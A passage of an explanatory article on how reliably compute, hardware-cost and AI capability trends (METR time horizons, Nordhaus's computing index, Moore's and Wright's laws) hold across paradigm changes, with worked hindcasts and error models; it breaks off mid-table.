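# How reliably compute and capability trends survive changes of underlying paradigm

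## Trends, paradigm changes and hindcasts

Trend extrapolation forecasts a measured quantity, such as the price of solar panels, the speed of computers or the ability of AI systems, by extending its past rate of change. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes two steps, fitting a curve to historical data and then continuing it into the future. Success depends on choosing a suitable curve. It also depends on whether the causes of the past rate will continue to produce it, which the data cannot confirm. Engineers may replace the technology behind a trend before the date being forecast.

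In March 2025 METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, published a trend in the length of tasks AI models can complete, which forecasters soon took up. Its researchers gave AI models 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between a second and 30 hours, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. For each model they fitted a curve of success rate against human working time. The model's time horizon is the working time at which this curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. Between those models, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. The researchers calculated that if this continued, AI systems would within five years do many software tasks that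 take a person a month.

For most of those six years, models improved mainly because developers trained larger networks on more text to predict the next word. By 2024 developers were also relying on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a reward when the outcome is right. Kwa and colleagues listed this among the factors that could change the trend. Could a forecaster in March 2025 have relied on this steady trend, which came mostly from next-word prediction, to hold over years in which developers would increasingly use reinforcement learning?

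### Rates on a logarithmic scale

A quantity that doubles at a fixed interval grows exponentially. On an ordinary scale its graph hugs the axis for years and then shoots up, and the last few points swamp the rest. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal multiples: the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. Steady doubling then gives a straight line,

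ln y = a + bt,

where y is the quantity, t is time in years, a sets the height of the line and b is its slope. If the doubling time is T years, the log slope b equals ln 2 / T, or about 0.693 / T, and the quantity grows each year by the factor e^b. Seven months is 0.583 years, which gives a log slope of 1.19 and a yearly factor of 3.3.

| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Log slope (per year) | Time for a tenfold gain |
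|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | 0.35 | 6.6 years |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 0.69 | 3.3 years |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 1.19 | 1.9 years |
| 135 days | 6.5 | 1.87 | 1.2 years |

The last column explains a remark in METR's announcement of the trend, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that if every measurement were wrong by a factor of ten, the date at which AI reaches a given level would move by only about two years. Errors in the slope move the date much more. Kwa and colleagues worked through the case of o1, a model from December 2024 with a time horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours from there takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. Halving the starting value delays the date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

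The past slope is also the more precisely known of the two numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human working times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times, as large as differences between people could plausibly cause, would shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This supports the measurement of the past slope but is not evidence about whether the slope will last.

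Whether a trend is straight on a logarithmic scale also depends on the unit of measurement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives an example from METR's tasks. Between roughly 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models improving at a steady pace would therefore move through that range quickly, and the graph would show an acceleration that nothing new had caused.

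### What counts as a paradigm change

In forecasting, a paradigm change is the replacement of the main technique behind a quantity by one that works on a different principle. Computer makers went through one when they moved from vacuum tubes, which switch a current of electrons in an evacuated bulb, to transistors, which switch it inside a solid semiconductor. Calculations per second could still be counted before and after the change. A better tube or a smaller transistor is not a paradigm change, because it works on the same principle as before. This meaning is much narrower than in Thomas Kuhn's history of science, where a paradigm is a whole framework of theory and practice.

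The boundaries between paradigms are partly a matter of judgement. An integrated circuit puts many transistors on one chip, and whether that is a new principle or a new way of manufacturing the old one depends on the level of detail considered. Reasoning models raise the same question in AI. They are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering, but they can be the same kind of neural network as their predecessors, with a different training signal. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, ask whether AI's recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and doubt that benchmark curves can settle it.

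Someone who sees a bend in a curve and then looks for a new technique behind it will nearly always find one. A fair test of forecasts therefore needs a list of paradigm changes compiled from the engineering record by someone who has not yet looked at the curves.

### Continuation, level jump and slope change

A trend can continue, with the usual scatter around the same line. It can make a level jump, a sudden gain worth many years of earlier progress, and then resume its old pace on a higher line. Or its slope can undergo a lasting change, upwards or downwards. Statisticians call a lasting change in the process that generates the data a structural break, a term that covers both level jumps and slope changes.

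A level jump raises a in the equation above and leaves b unchanged. Dividing the size of the jump, in logarithms, by b converts it into years of progress. A tenfold jump equals 6.6 years of progress in a technology that doubles every two years, but only 1.9 years in one that doubles every seven months, so a gain that would be a historic break in a slow field can be a modest surprise in a fast one. If a forecaster misses the break, the error from a level jump stays the same size from then on, while the error from a slope change grows every year.

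In 2025, the first year of heavy reinforcement learning, AI time horizons grew faster than their earlier trend but more slowly than some arguments had suggested. On the forum LessWrong, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. ryan_greenblatt saw no very large jump, but the doubling time had shortened to about 135 days in 2025, from about 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. If the faster pace held, a forecast that assumed 210 days would be too low by a factor of nearly two after one year and about seven and a half after three.

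Kwa and colleagues thought that training models to act as agents was more likely than not to speed up the trend, and they expected limits on computing power to slow it somewhat. They also allowed that the gains of 2024 and 2025 might be a one-time boost from picking the easiest improvements, in which case growth would slow again. While a one-time boost is being phased in, it looks the same on a graph as a lasting change of slope.

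### Compute, algorithms and capability

The AI examples use three terms. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers). Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Capability is what the finished model can do, as measured by, for example, the time horizon.

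The effects of compute growth and algorithmic progress multiply. If training compute triples in a year while better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result, the effect is the same as using six times as much compute with the old algorithms. On a natural-log scale, the slopes add (1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79). Kwa and colleagues cite a doubling of training compute every six to ten months, or a factor of 2.3 to 4 per year.

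The rate at which this combined growth produces capability is not fixed in advance. From GPT-2 to the models of early 2025, the compute behind the leading language models rose at least 10,000-fold, with algorithmic progress on top, while the time horizon rose about 3,300-fold. A new training method can change that rate. Kwa and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning after the main training run may lengthen time horizons more per unit of compute than the main run does. Reasoning models also use much more compute while answering, which training compute doesn't include. A paradigm change can therefore change the capability trend while the trend in training compute continues as before, and a new kind of chip might do the reverse.

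Because any one benchmark soon becomes too easy, some forecasters use a capability index, which gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks of differing difficulty. METR used the Epoch Capabilities Index in a November 2026 assessment of the AI company Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the assessment found capabilities had advanced since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the preceding year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If that is right, the slope of a capability trend can change substantially without a change of paradigm.

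### Hindcasts

One way to test a forecasting method is to make hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a past date, using only the data available then, and scored against what followed. Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), made as many hindcasts as their data allowed, moving the assumed date forward and refitting the trend each time. Hindcasts can easily include information from after the assumed date. Lafond and colleagues, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), assumed that the forecaster already knew future production volumes. They did so openly, to isolate the method under test, but a real forecaster would have to predict those volumes too.

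The score is the log error, which is the natural logarithm of the actual value divided by the forecast value. A perfect forecast scores 0, and an outcome twice the forecast scores 0.69. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it was made and the date it is about, and is unrelated to METR's time horizon.

METR's trend allows a small hindcast. In March 2025, the best model METR had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, with a time horizon of 56 minutes. The original doubling time was 212 days, according to Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Nine months of growth at that rate multiplies the time horizon by 2.4, to 137 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, reached 289 minutes on the same task set (METR, 2026). The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.1, a log error of 0.75. However, METR's uncertainty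 range for Opus 4.5 runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the forecast may have been nearly right, and a single hindcast is weak evidence in any case.

Forecasts made in advance can also be hard to score. In January 2026, Cotra noted that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and guessed 24 hours to allow for a faster recent pace (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR had measured a model at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. METR warns that its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, so it may never be possible to score Cotra's forecast properly.

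Quite different curves can fit the same past data, so a good fit does not show that a trend will continue. The early part of an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, looks like an exponential. METR declined to fit an S-curve to its data because small differences in the early points produce wildly different ceilings. An exponential fitted the data far better than a straight line on an ordinary scale or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but that comparison covers only past years. Error bars are limited in the same way. Kwa and colleagues give a 95% range of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, which reflects variation in the tasks sampled and in the results of the test runs. They attribute most of their uncertainty about the future to possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, and the range includes neither.

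Hindcasts from many technologies can help answer the question about METR's forecaster by showing whether, among forecasts with the same horizon, log errors are larger when a paradigm change falls between the forecast date and the target date. The horizons have to match because errors tend to grow with the horizon and a longer interval is more likely to include a paradigm change, so an unmatched comparison would find an effect even if there were none. The comparison has to use absolute log errors, since upward and downward breaks would otherwise cancel out. Some cases will still be hard to classify. OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model, when METR published its trend, so whether a paradigm change falls inside the nine-month hindcast above depends on whether one dates the change from the first such product or from when the new method became the main one.

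## Choosing the quantity to extrapolate, with computing hardware as the example

A hindcast that spans a paradigm change needs a quantity that can still be measured after the change. The builders of the first electronic computers cared about how long vacuum tubes lasted, since one dead tube could spoil a calculation. But a forecaster who extended the trend in tube life from 1950 to 1970 could not have checked the forecast, because computer makers had stopped using tubes. The number of calculations per dollar could be measured in both years.

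Vacuum tube life and clock speed (the number of internal steps a processor takes each second) describe components, and the price of a mainframe describes a device. Calculations per second per dollar describes a function, meaning what the user gets regardless of the technology that provides it. A functional measure can remain usable after the underlying technology is replaced, though its trend may still change.

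### From clerks to integrated circuits

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) contains the longest functional record in computing, with prices and performance for 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus's unit of computer power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. To calculate the cost per unit, he spread each machine's price over its working life, added running costs and divided by its power.

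No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several together. He used addition times for early machines, formulas combining arithmetic speed with memory for mid-century ones, and suites of test programs for recent ones. Errors could have built up at each link, so a colleague checked the index by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation by this direct test and 410 billion times by the linked index, so the links added very little error for plain arithmetic.

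Nordhaus estimated that computing has improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the measure. Speed alone gives the lowest figures, cost in constant dollars gives about 7 trillion, and cost relative to wages gives the highest.

Almost none of this gain came before the Second World War. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with its adding machine worked six times as fast as one without. Mechanical calculators then improved so slowly that in Tokyo in 1946 a champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four contests out of five. Relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes, still had to move a piece of metal for every step, whereas a vacuum tube moves only electrons. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an earlier version of the study, lists the Harvard Mark II,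 a relay machine of 1948, at eight additions a second and ENIAC, a tube machine of 1946, at 5,000.

To measure the pace in each period, Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of cost and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that.

| Period | Main technology | Yearly fall in cost (log slope) | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Manual, mechanical, relays | 0.006 | 116 years |
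| 1945–55 | Vacuum tubes | 0.451 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | Tubes, then transistors | 0.425 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | Transistors, integrated circuits | 0.363 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | Microprocessors | 0.216 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | Microprocessors | 0.743 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 0.608 | 1.1 years |

The large break came with electronics. A separate test put the most likely year of the break at 1944, though the data could not clearly distinguish it from nearby years.

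The fitted trend has no separate break at the change from tubes to transistors. Transistor machines enter the sample in 1956 and tube machines leave it in 1961, yet the slope changed by only 0.026 in 1955, with a standard error of 0.108. With an error that large, the real change could have been about 0.2 in either direction, which would be large. The method also joins the segments of the fitted line end to end, so it cannot show a sudden jump in level.

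Comparing individual machines is a better way to check for a jump. BRLESC, a 1961 US Army computer that Nordhaus classed as a tube machine, scores 0.39 on the cost scale of the 2002 data. Three transistor machines from 1960 to 1962 score 0.25 (the PDP-1), 0.36 (the Univac III) and 0.95 (the Zuse Z23). Late tube machines could therefore still compete with transistor machines on cost, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden gain from transistors.

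The other clear break in the table is the acceleration of 1985, but engineers were building computers around microprocessors both before and after that date. Nordhaus attributed the gains in the three decades before 2006 to improvements within one underlying technology. Personal computers were spreading in the 1980s, so the acceleration could be a late effect of the first microprocessor, from 1971, but a paradigm change that may take effect 14 years later is of little use to a forecaster. Nordhaus could not explain or date the slowdown before 1985. In the 2002 version, which let the slope change in 1940, 1950 and so on, the slowdown began in 1960.

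A component measure such as cycles per second can grow much faster or slower than computer power. Between the machines of 1900–39 and those of the 1940s, the median number of cycles per second rose about 33,000-fold, while computer power rose only 94-fold. From the 1940s to 2000–06, cycles per second rose 72,000-fold and computer power 500 million-fold, as designers added memory, longer words and more work per cycle.

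Moore's law is also about a component. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lowered the rate. Some accounts give the revised doubling time as two years and others, including Nordhaus's, as 18 months. Over a decade, doubling every two years gives a 32-fold gain and doubling every 18 months gives about a 100-fold gain, so any extrapolation of Moore's law has to specify the doubling time. From 1982 to 2001, computer power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than even the 18-month version implies.

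### A hindcast across the arrival of the transistor

Suppose a forecaster in 1955, the year before transistor machines enter the sample, extends the 1945–55 slope for twenty years. The forecaster predicts that the logarithm of cost will fall by 20 × 0.451 = 9.02, a factor of 8,300 in cost. By the slopes in the table, it actually fell by 10 × 0.425 + 10 × 0.363 = 7.88, a factor of 2,600. The log error is 1.14, so computation in 1975 cost about three times the forecast. At the slower pace that followed, cost reached the level forecast for 1975 about five years late.

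A forecaster who extrapolated the pre-war trend in 1945 would have done far worse, predicting a fall of about 11% by 1965. The actual fall was 6,400-fold, so the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 5,700.

The 1955 forecaster's slope, however, depends on data from after 1955. Nordhaus fitted all the slopes together, using data up to 2006, and the 1945–55 segment has to join the pre-war level to the transistor-era level. Its slope therefore includes part of the one-off gain from replacing moving parts with tubes.

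A fairer hindcast uses only machines that existed by 1955, which in the 2002 data means sixteen electronic machines dated 1946 to 1955. A least-squares line through the logarithms of their costs falls by only 0.21 a year, with a standard error of 0.12. Extended to 1975, the line gives a cost of 0.23 on the 2002 scale. The actual cost, interpolated between Nordhaus's representative machines for 1970 and 1980, is about 0.011. This time the forecast is too high by a factor of about 20, a log error of −3.0.

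So the direction of the error depends on whether later data leak into the fit. We also cannot attribute the fairer forecast's larger error to the transistor, because an uncertainty of 0.12 in the slope grows to about 2.5 over twenty years. A forecast fitted to ten years of scattered data could therefore miss by this much even if the pace had never changed.

### When the rate itself is rising

Growth has also accelerated in other long records of information technology. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested six functional measures: the physical performance and the cost of data storage, data transmission and calculation. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only record-setting points, such as the fastest machine to date, and allowed for correlated errors between neighbouring points. They rejected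 a constant exponential rate in all six series.

A rising rate makes a straight-line forecast fall short, and the shortfall grows faster than the horizon. Suppose the log slope increases by c every year. A line fitted to the last W years has the slope of the middle of that window, which is W/2 years out of date. If a forecaster extends the latest value h years ahead at that slope, the log error is

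c × h × (W + h) / 2.

Between 1945 and 2006 Nordhaus's slopes rose by about 0.01 a year on average, though very unevenly. With c at 0.01 and a window of 20 years, the error is 1.5 after ten years, a factor of 4.5, and 4.0 after twenty years, a factor of 55. A longer window gives a more precise slope when the rate is constant, but when the rate is rising, the older data pull the slope further below the current rate. A 40-year window therefore raises the ten-year error to a factor of 12.

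Extending the acceleration is no safer, because it is unclear from the data what kind of acceleration it is. Nagy and colleagues found that a curve with steadily shrinking doubling times fitted the past about as well as two straight lines with a bend between them. The first curve reaches infinity at a finite date, so it has to fail at some point, while the second implies no further acceleration. The researchers also doubted the two-line version for forecasting, because a trend that has bent once could bend again. They declined to treat their estimated bends as technological revolutions.

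### Why processors stopped getting faster

The next bend in computing went the other way. For decades, making transistors smaller had also made them faster without making the chip hotter. Switching a transistor means charging and discharging a tiny store of electricity, so the power it uses is roughly

P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. If engineers shrink every dimension to 70% of its former size, twice as many transistors fit into the same area. Capacitance falls to 70%. If the engineers also cut the voltage to 70% and raise the clock speed by 40%, each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half as much power as before. Twice as many transistors at half the power give off the same heat. This is Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard.

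It ended around 2004 because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor that switches at a lower voltage does not turn off completely, and the leakage current rises exponentially as the switching voltage falls. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink and the same increase in clock speed leave the power per transistor unchanged, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles. Coolers could not keep up for more than a generation or two, so manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors for additional cores, complete processing units that work side by side on one chip.

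When the trend slowed depends on the measure. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 with an industry benchmark that gives two kinds of score. The speed score is based on how long a machine takes to finish one task, and the rate score on how many tasks it completes in a given time. After 2005 speed scores improved more slowly, while rate scores kept close to their earlier pace until about 2015. Running work in parallel made up for stalled clock speeds, provided the user had many tasks or could split one into parts.

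The trend in cost was less reliable. The table gives Coyle and Hampton's rates of decline, converted to natural logarithms to match Nordhaus's. Integer work uses whole numbers, as in databases, and floating-point work uses decimals, as in weather models.

| Cost of computation | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, speed | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Floating-point, speed | 0.36 | 0.19 | −0.14 (cost rose) |
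| Integer, rate | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Floating-point, rate | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Average of the four | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Graphics processors | no data | 0.33 (from 2006) | 0.19 |

For ordinary processors, the average rate of cost decline more than halved after 2005, and the decline nearly stopped after 2015. Someone who extended the 2000–05 average to 2022 would have forecast a fall in cost of about 2,000-fold, but the actual fall was about tenfold. This error, a factor of about 200, is far larger than in either hindcast from 1955, even though the horizon is slightly shorter and nothing had replaced the transistor. Five years is a short base for a forecast, and the later prices reflect pandemic shortages and perhaps extra demand from AI, but the slowdown after 2005 came before both.

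The date of the slowdown is uncertain. The abstract of the working paper puts it in the mid-2010s "but not earlier", although the paper's estimates show a statistically significant slowdown after 2005 on three of the four measures. The abstract of the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), gives 2010. Coyle and Hampton let the slope change only in 2005, chosen because Dennard scaling had just ended, and in 2015, so their regression could not have dated the slowdown to 2010.

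### Graphics processors and the latest prices

Graphics processors (GPUs) apply the same operation to many numbers at once. They were first used for video games, and have been used for machine learning since about 2010. Their cost per calculation also fell more slowly after 2015 than before, but it kept falling much faster than the cost on ordinary processors.

Whether the overall cost of computation stayed near its earlier trend depends on how much of the computing GPUs do. Coyle and Hampton had no data on that, so they tried three assumptions. If GPUs' share of use grew from 1% in 2006 to 5% at the end of the period, the combined cost fell by 0.04 a year from 2015 to 2022, hardly faster than for ordinary processors. If the share grew to about half, the cost fell by 0.19 a year. With weights taken from the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, it fell by 0.14 a year. The same chips and prices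 can therefore show a near-stall or a steady decline, depending on the assumed GPU share.

More recent figures cover only AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year (90% range 36% to 66%) from 2023 to the end of 2025, a log slope of 0.40. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, also a log slope of about 0.40 a year. This is close to the slope for ordinary processors in 2000–05 and well below Nordhaus's slopes for 1985 to 2006, though the three sources measure performance in different ways.

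From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. A growth rate measured over less than one product generation mostly reflects where buyers are in the upgrade cycle. A forecaster with eighteen months of data could have concluded in mid-2024 that progress had stalled, or at the end of 2025 that it was running at nearly twice its usual rate.

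Small details of definition also matter. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak number of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision scores the same. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations, although developers now usually train AI at lower precision, where chips are faster. If chip designers focus on low-precision arithmetic, the 32-bit trend will flatten while AI developers keep getting more computation per dollar. Both sources use theoretical peak speeds and leave out the cost of electricity.

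### Choosing a measure in advance

If the present technology may not last until the target date, the forecaster should define the measure by what users need, without naming a component. The definition must still be narrow enough to match the need. For example, a company whose software has to do its steps one after another gained little from extra cores after 2005. The speed score was the right functional measure for that company, even though the score's trend broke, because calculations per dollar would have overstated the company's gains.

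Forecasters should write down the details before fitting a curve: which benchmark, what precision, whose prices, whether electricity counts, and how to weight different kinds of chip. These choices can matter more than a change of technology. Nordhaus compared his index with a benchmark for personal computers over 1992–2002 and found slopes of 0.62 and 0.52. Over twenty years, that gap compounds to a factor of more than seven, which is larger than the threefold error in the first hindcast across the arrival of the transistor.

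Component measures are still worth following because engineers can often explain what limits them. A chart of calculations per dollar in 2004 did not show that transistors were leaking current. A forecaster who also followed voltage and heat could have seen that one source of past gains was running out, though not how much parallel work would replace it.

The hardest error to avoid is choosing the measure with hindsight. In 2000 clock speed looked like a good trend to extend, since by Nordhaus's medians it had risen more than 20-fold between the 1980s and the 1990s. Extending it now seems an obvious mistake only because clock speed stalled, and because histories of computing tend to show calculations per dollar, which did not stall. Testing extrapolation only on measures that people still plot today makes it look more reliable than it was. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson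 on a related temptation, that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments", and the same is true of the selection of measures.

A fair test lists the measures that practitioners were following at the forecast date and scores all of them. A measure that disappeared along with its technology, such as vacuum tube life, stays on the list as one that could not be forecast. A fair test also holds forecasters to the series they named at the time. Someone who in 2005 forecast the cost of parallel arithmetic on whatever chip did it most cheaply can count the later gains from GPUs, but someone who forecast the cost of computation on ordinary processors has to accept the factor of 200.

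## Testing extrapolation on the past of many technologies

A single hindcast, such as the one across the arrival of the transistor, may succeed or fail by luck. Researchers have therefore run the same test on dozens of technologies and pooled the errors to get a baseline for how wrong a simple extrapolation usually is after one, ten or twenty years. An error near a paradigm change is unusual only if it is larger than that baseline.

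### Thousands of forecasts from a few dozen records

The transistor illustrates how Farmer and Lafond test forecasts in *How predictable is technological progress?* Their record for it has 38 yearly costs. They start the hindcast in the sixth year, when a forecaster would have known five year-to-year changes, and average those changes, in logarithms, to estimate the rate. Extending that rate from the sixth year's cost gives a forecast for each of the 32 remaining years, and they calculate the log error of each forecast. They then move to the seventh year, drop the oldest change, add the newest and make 31 more forecasts. Repeating this until only one year is left to forecast gives 528 forecasts for the transistor alone.

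Farmer and Lafond set m, the number of yearly changes in the window, to five for most of their tests. They admitted this was very small, but chose it because a short window allows more forecasts from a short record. They made 8,212 forecasts for 53 technologies and kept the 6,391 that extended no more than 20 years ahead.

These forecasts overlap heavily. One unusual year in transistor prices affects every window that includes it and every forecast that spans it, so the 6,391 errors carry much less information than 6,391 independent errors would.

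### Does cost follow time or production?

Hindcasts can also compare rival forecasting rules, provided all of them face the same records. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six rules on 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. The two best known are Moore's law and Wright's law. Moore's law, in the general sense that these researchers use, is that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, is that cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. With y for cost, t for time and x for cumulative production, the two laws are

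ln y = b − μt (Moore) and ln y = b − w ln x (Wright).

The comparison of six rules also included Wright's law with a one-year lag and Goddard's rule, in which cost depends on the current year's production, as it would if economies of scale drove all progress. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's rule combines annual and cumulative production, and Nordhaus's combines time and cumulative production.

Nordhaus's rule fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so a regression can split the effect between them in many ways that fit the past equally well but give different forecasts.

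The other five rules were almost equally accurate across 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law did best, Moore's law did slightly worse at long horizons, and Goddard's rule did worse at short ones. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between rules. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. A forecaster therefore gains more from knowing how erratic a technology has been than from choosing between Moore's law and Wright's law.

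Errors grew with the horizon in a regular way. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the absolute error rose roughly along a straight line,

√|error| = a + b × h,

where h is the horizon in years and the error is in powers of ten. Depending on the rule, a was between 0.16 and 0.19 and b between 0.024 and 0.028. With middle values, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 3 after twenty. The paper's abstract gives the growth as 2.5% a year, but that is the growth of the square root, and the error itself grows faster and faster.

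### Why the two laws tie

If cost falls at a constant rate μ and cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, cumulative production doubles every ln 2 / r years and cost falls by the same fraction with each doubling. Wright's law therefore holds with an exponent of w = μ/r, and it gives the same forecast as extrapolating the fall in cost over time. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the data support it. For transistors, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* lists a cost decline of 0.498 a year and growth in cumulative production of 0.582. Their ratio is 0.856, close to the directly fitted exponent of 0.849.

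Production rarely grows at a constant rate, but cumulative production grows more smoothly because it is a running total. For primary magnesium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.63 for output and only 0.21 for cumulative output. Lafond and colleagues showed that Wright's law can clearly outperform Moore's only if cumulative production grows unevenly, since steady growth is hard to distinguish from the passage of time. They rewrote Wright's law so that each year's change in cost depends on that year's growth in cumulative production, and tested it on 51 technologies. Its forecasts were only slightly better than those of Moore's law, even though they gave it the true future production. When one law's forecast had a large error, the other's usually had a large error in the same direction.

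The two laws would make different predictions after a lasting change in production growth. If solar panel production suddenly started growing faster, Wright's law would predict that costs fall faster too, while Moore's law would predict that they keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to find out which is right. The answer matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise production, but the government would also need to know whether production causes costs to fall, which a correlation can't show.

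To use Wright's law, a forecaster also has to decide whose production counts. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers (machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen), found that different defensible assumptions about how experience spreads between designs and regions led to materially different forecasts, even with the same learning rate (the percentage fall in cost per doubling of production). This is harder at a paradigm change, because the forecaster must decide whether experience with the old technique counts towards the new one. Moore's law doesn't require this decision and is nearly as accurate for forecasting cost at a given date.

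### A random walk instead of a fitted line

Nagy and colleagues fitted a line to all the earlier data and read their forecasts off it. Farmer and Lafond kept Moore's law but treated surprises differently. In their model, a random walk with drift,

ln y(t) = ln y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

The drift μ is the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, so it is now negative when cost falls. The random shock n(t) has standard deviation K, the volatility. A shock in the random walk permanently shifts the cost from which later changes start, whereas in the fitted-line model cost returns to the line after one year.

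Solar electricity illustrates the difference. Its cost rose in the years before 2009, partly because materials became more expensive. Nagy and colleagues' forecast from data up to 2009 dropped sharply in its first year, only to return to the long-run trend line. A random walk forecast would have started from the latest cost and fallen at the average rate.

The random walk forecast better on average, especially at short horizons. It also explains why errors grow with the horizon, because its shocks accumulate. If shocks instead vanished after a year and the forecaster knew the line exactly, a twenty-year forecast would be as accurate as a one-year forecast. Nagy and colleagues had considered starting from the latest data point but kept the fitted line because earlier work had presented the laws that way and because the line's errors were more stable.

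In the random walk, the estimated drift is the change in log cost over the last m years, divided by m. It depends only on the first and last points of that period, and the points between them affect only the estimate of volatility.

### How fast errors should grow

A random-walk forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year, and over h years their variances add up to h × K². The estimated drift is also slightly off. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake in each of the h years, which contributes h² × K²/m. Farmer and Lafond divided each squared error by the forecaster's own estimate of K², so that they could pool errors from milk and microchips on one scale. The expected value of this normalised squared error is

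(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m).

The h inside the second bracket comes from new shocks, and h²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the window, and the drift term is larger at longer horizons. The fraction in front reflects the difficulty of estimating volatility from only m changes. If a short window happens to be calm, the forecaster underestimates K, and an ordinary error then looks very large. The fraction is 2 for a window of five changes and approaches 1 as the window gets longer.

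Over its full record, the transistor had a drift of −0.50 a year and a volatility of 0.24. Ten years at that drift lower the logarithm of cost by 5, which divides cost by about 148. If we treat the volatility as known, the fraction in front drops out. With m = 5, the remaining bracket is 10 + 100/5 = 30, so the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.24 × √30, or about 1.31, which is a factor of 3.7 in cost. A fall by a factor of between about 40 and 550 would therefore be within one standard deviation of the forecast. At 0.50 a year, an error of 1.31 means cost reaches the forecast level about 2.6 years early or late.

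| Horizon | Forecast fall in transistor cost | Error factor, m = 5 | Error factor, m = 16 | Error factor, m = 5, with correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
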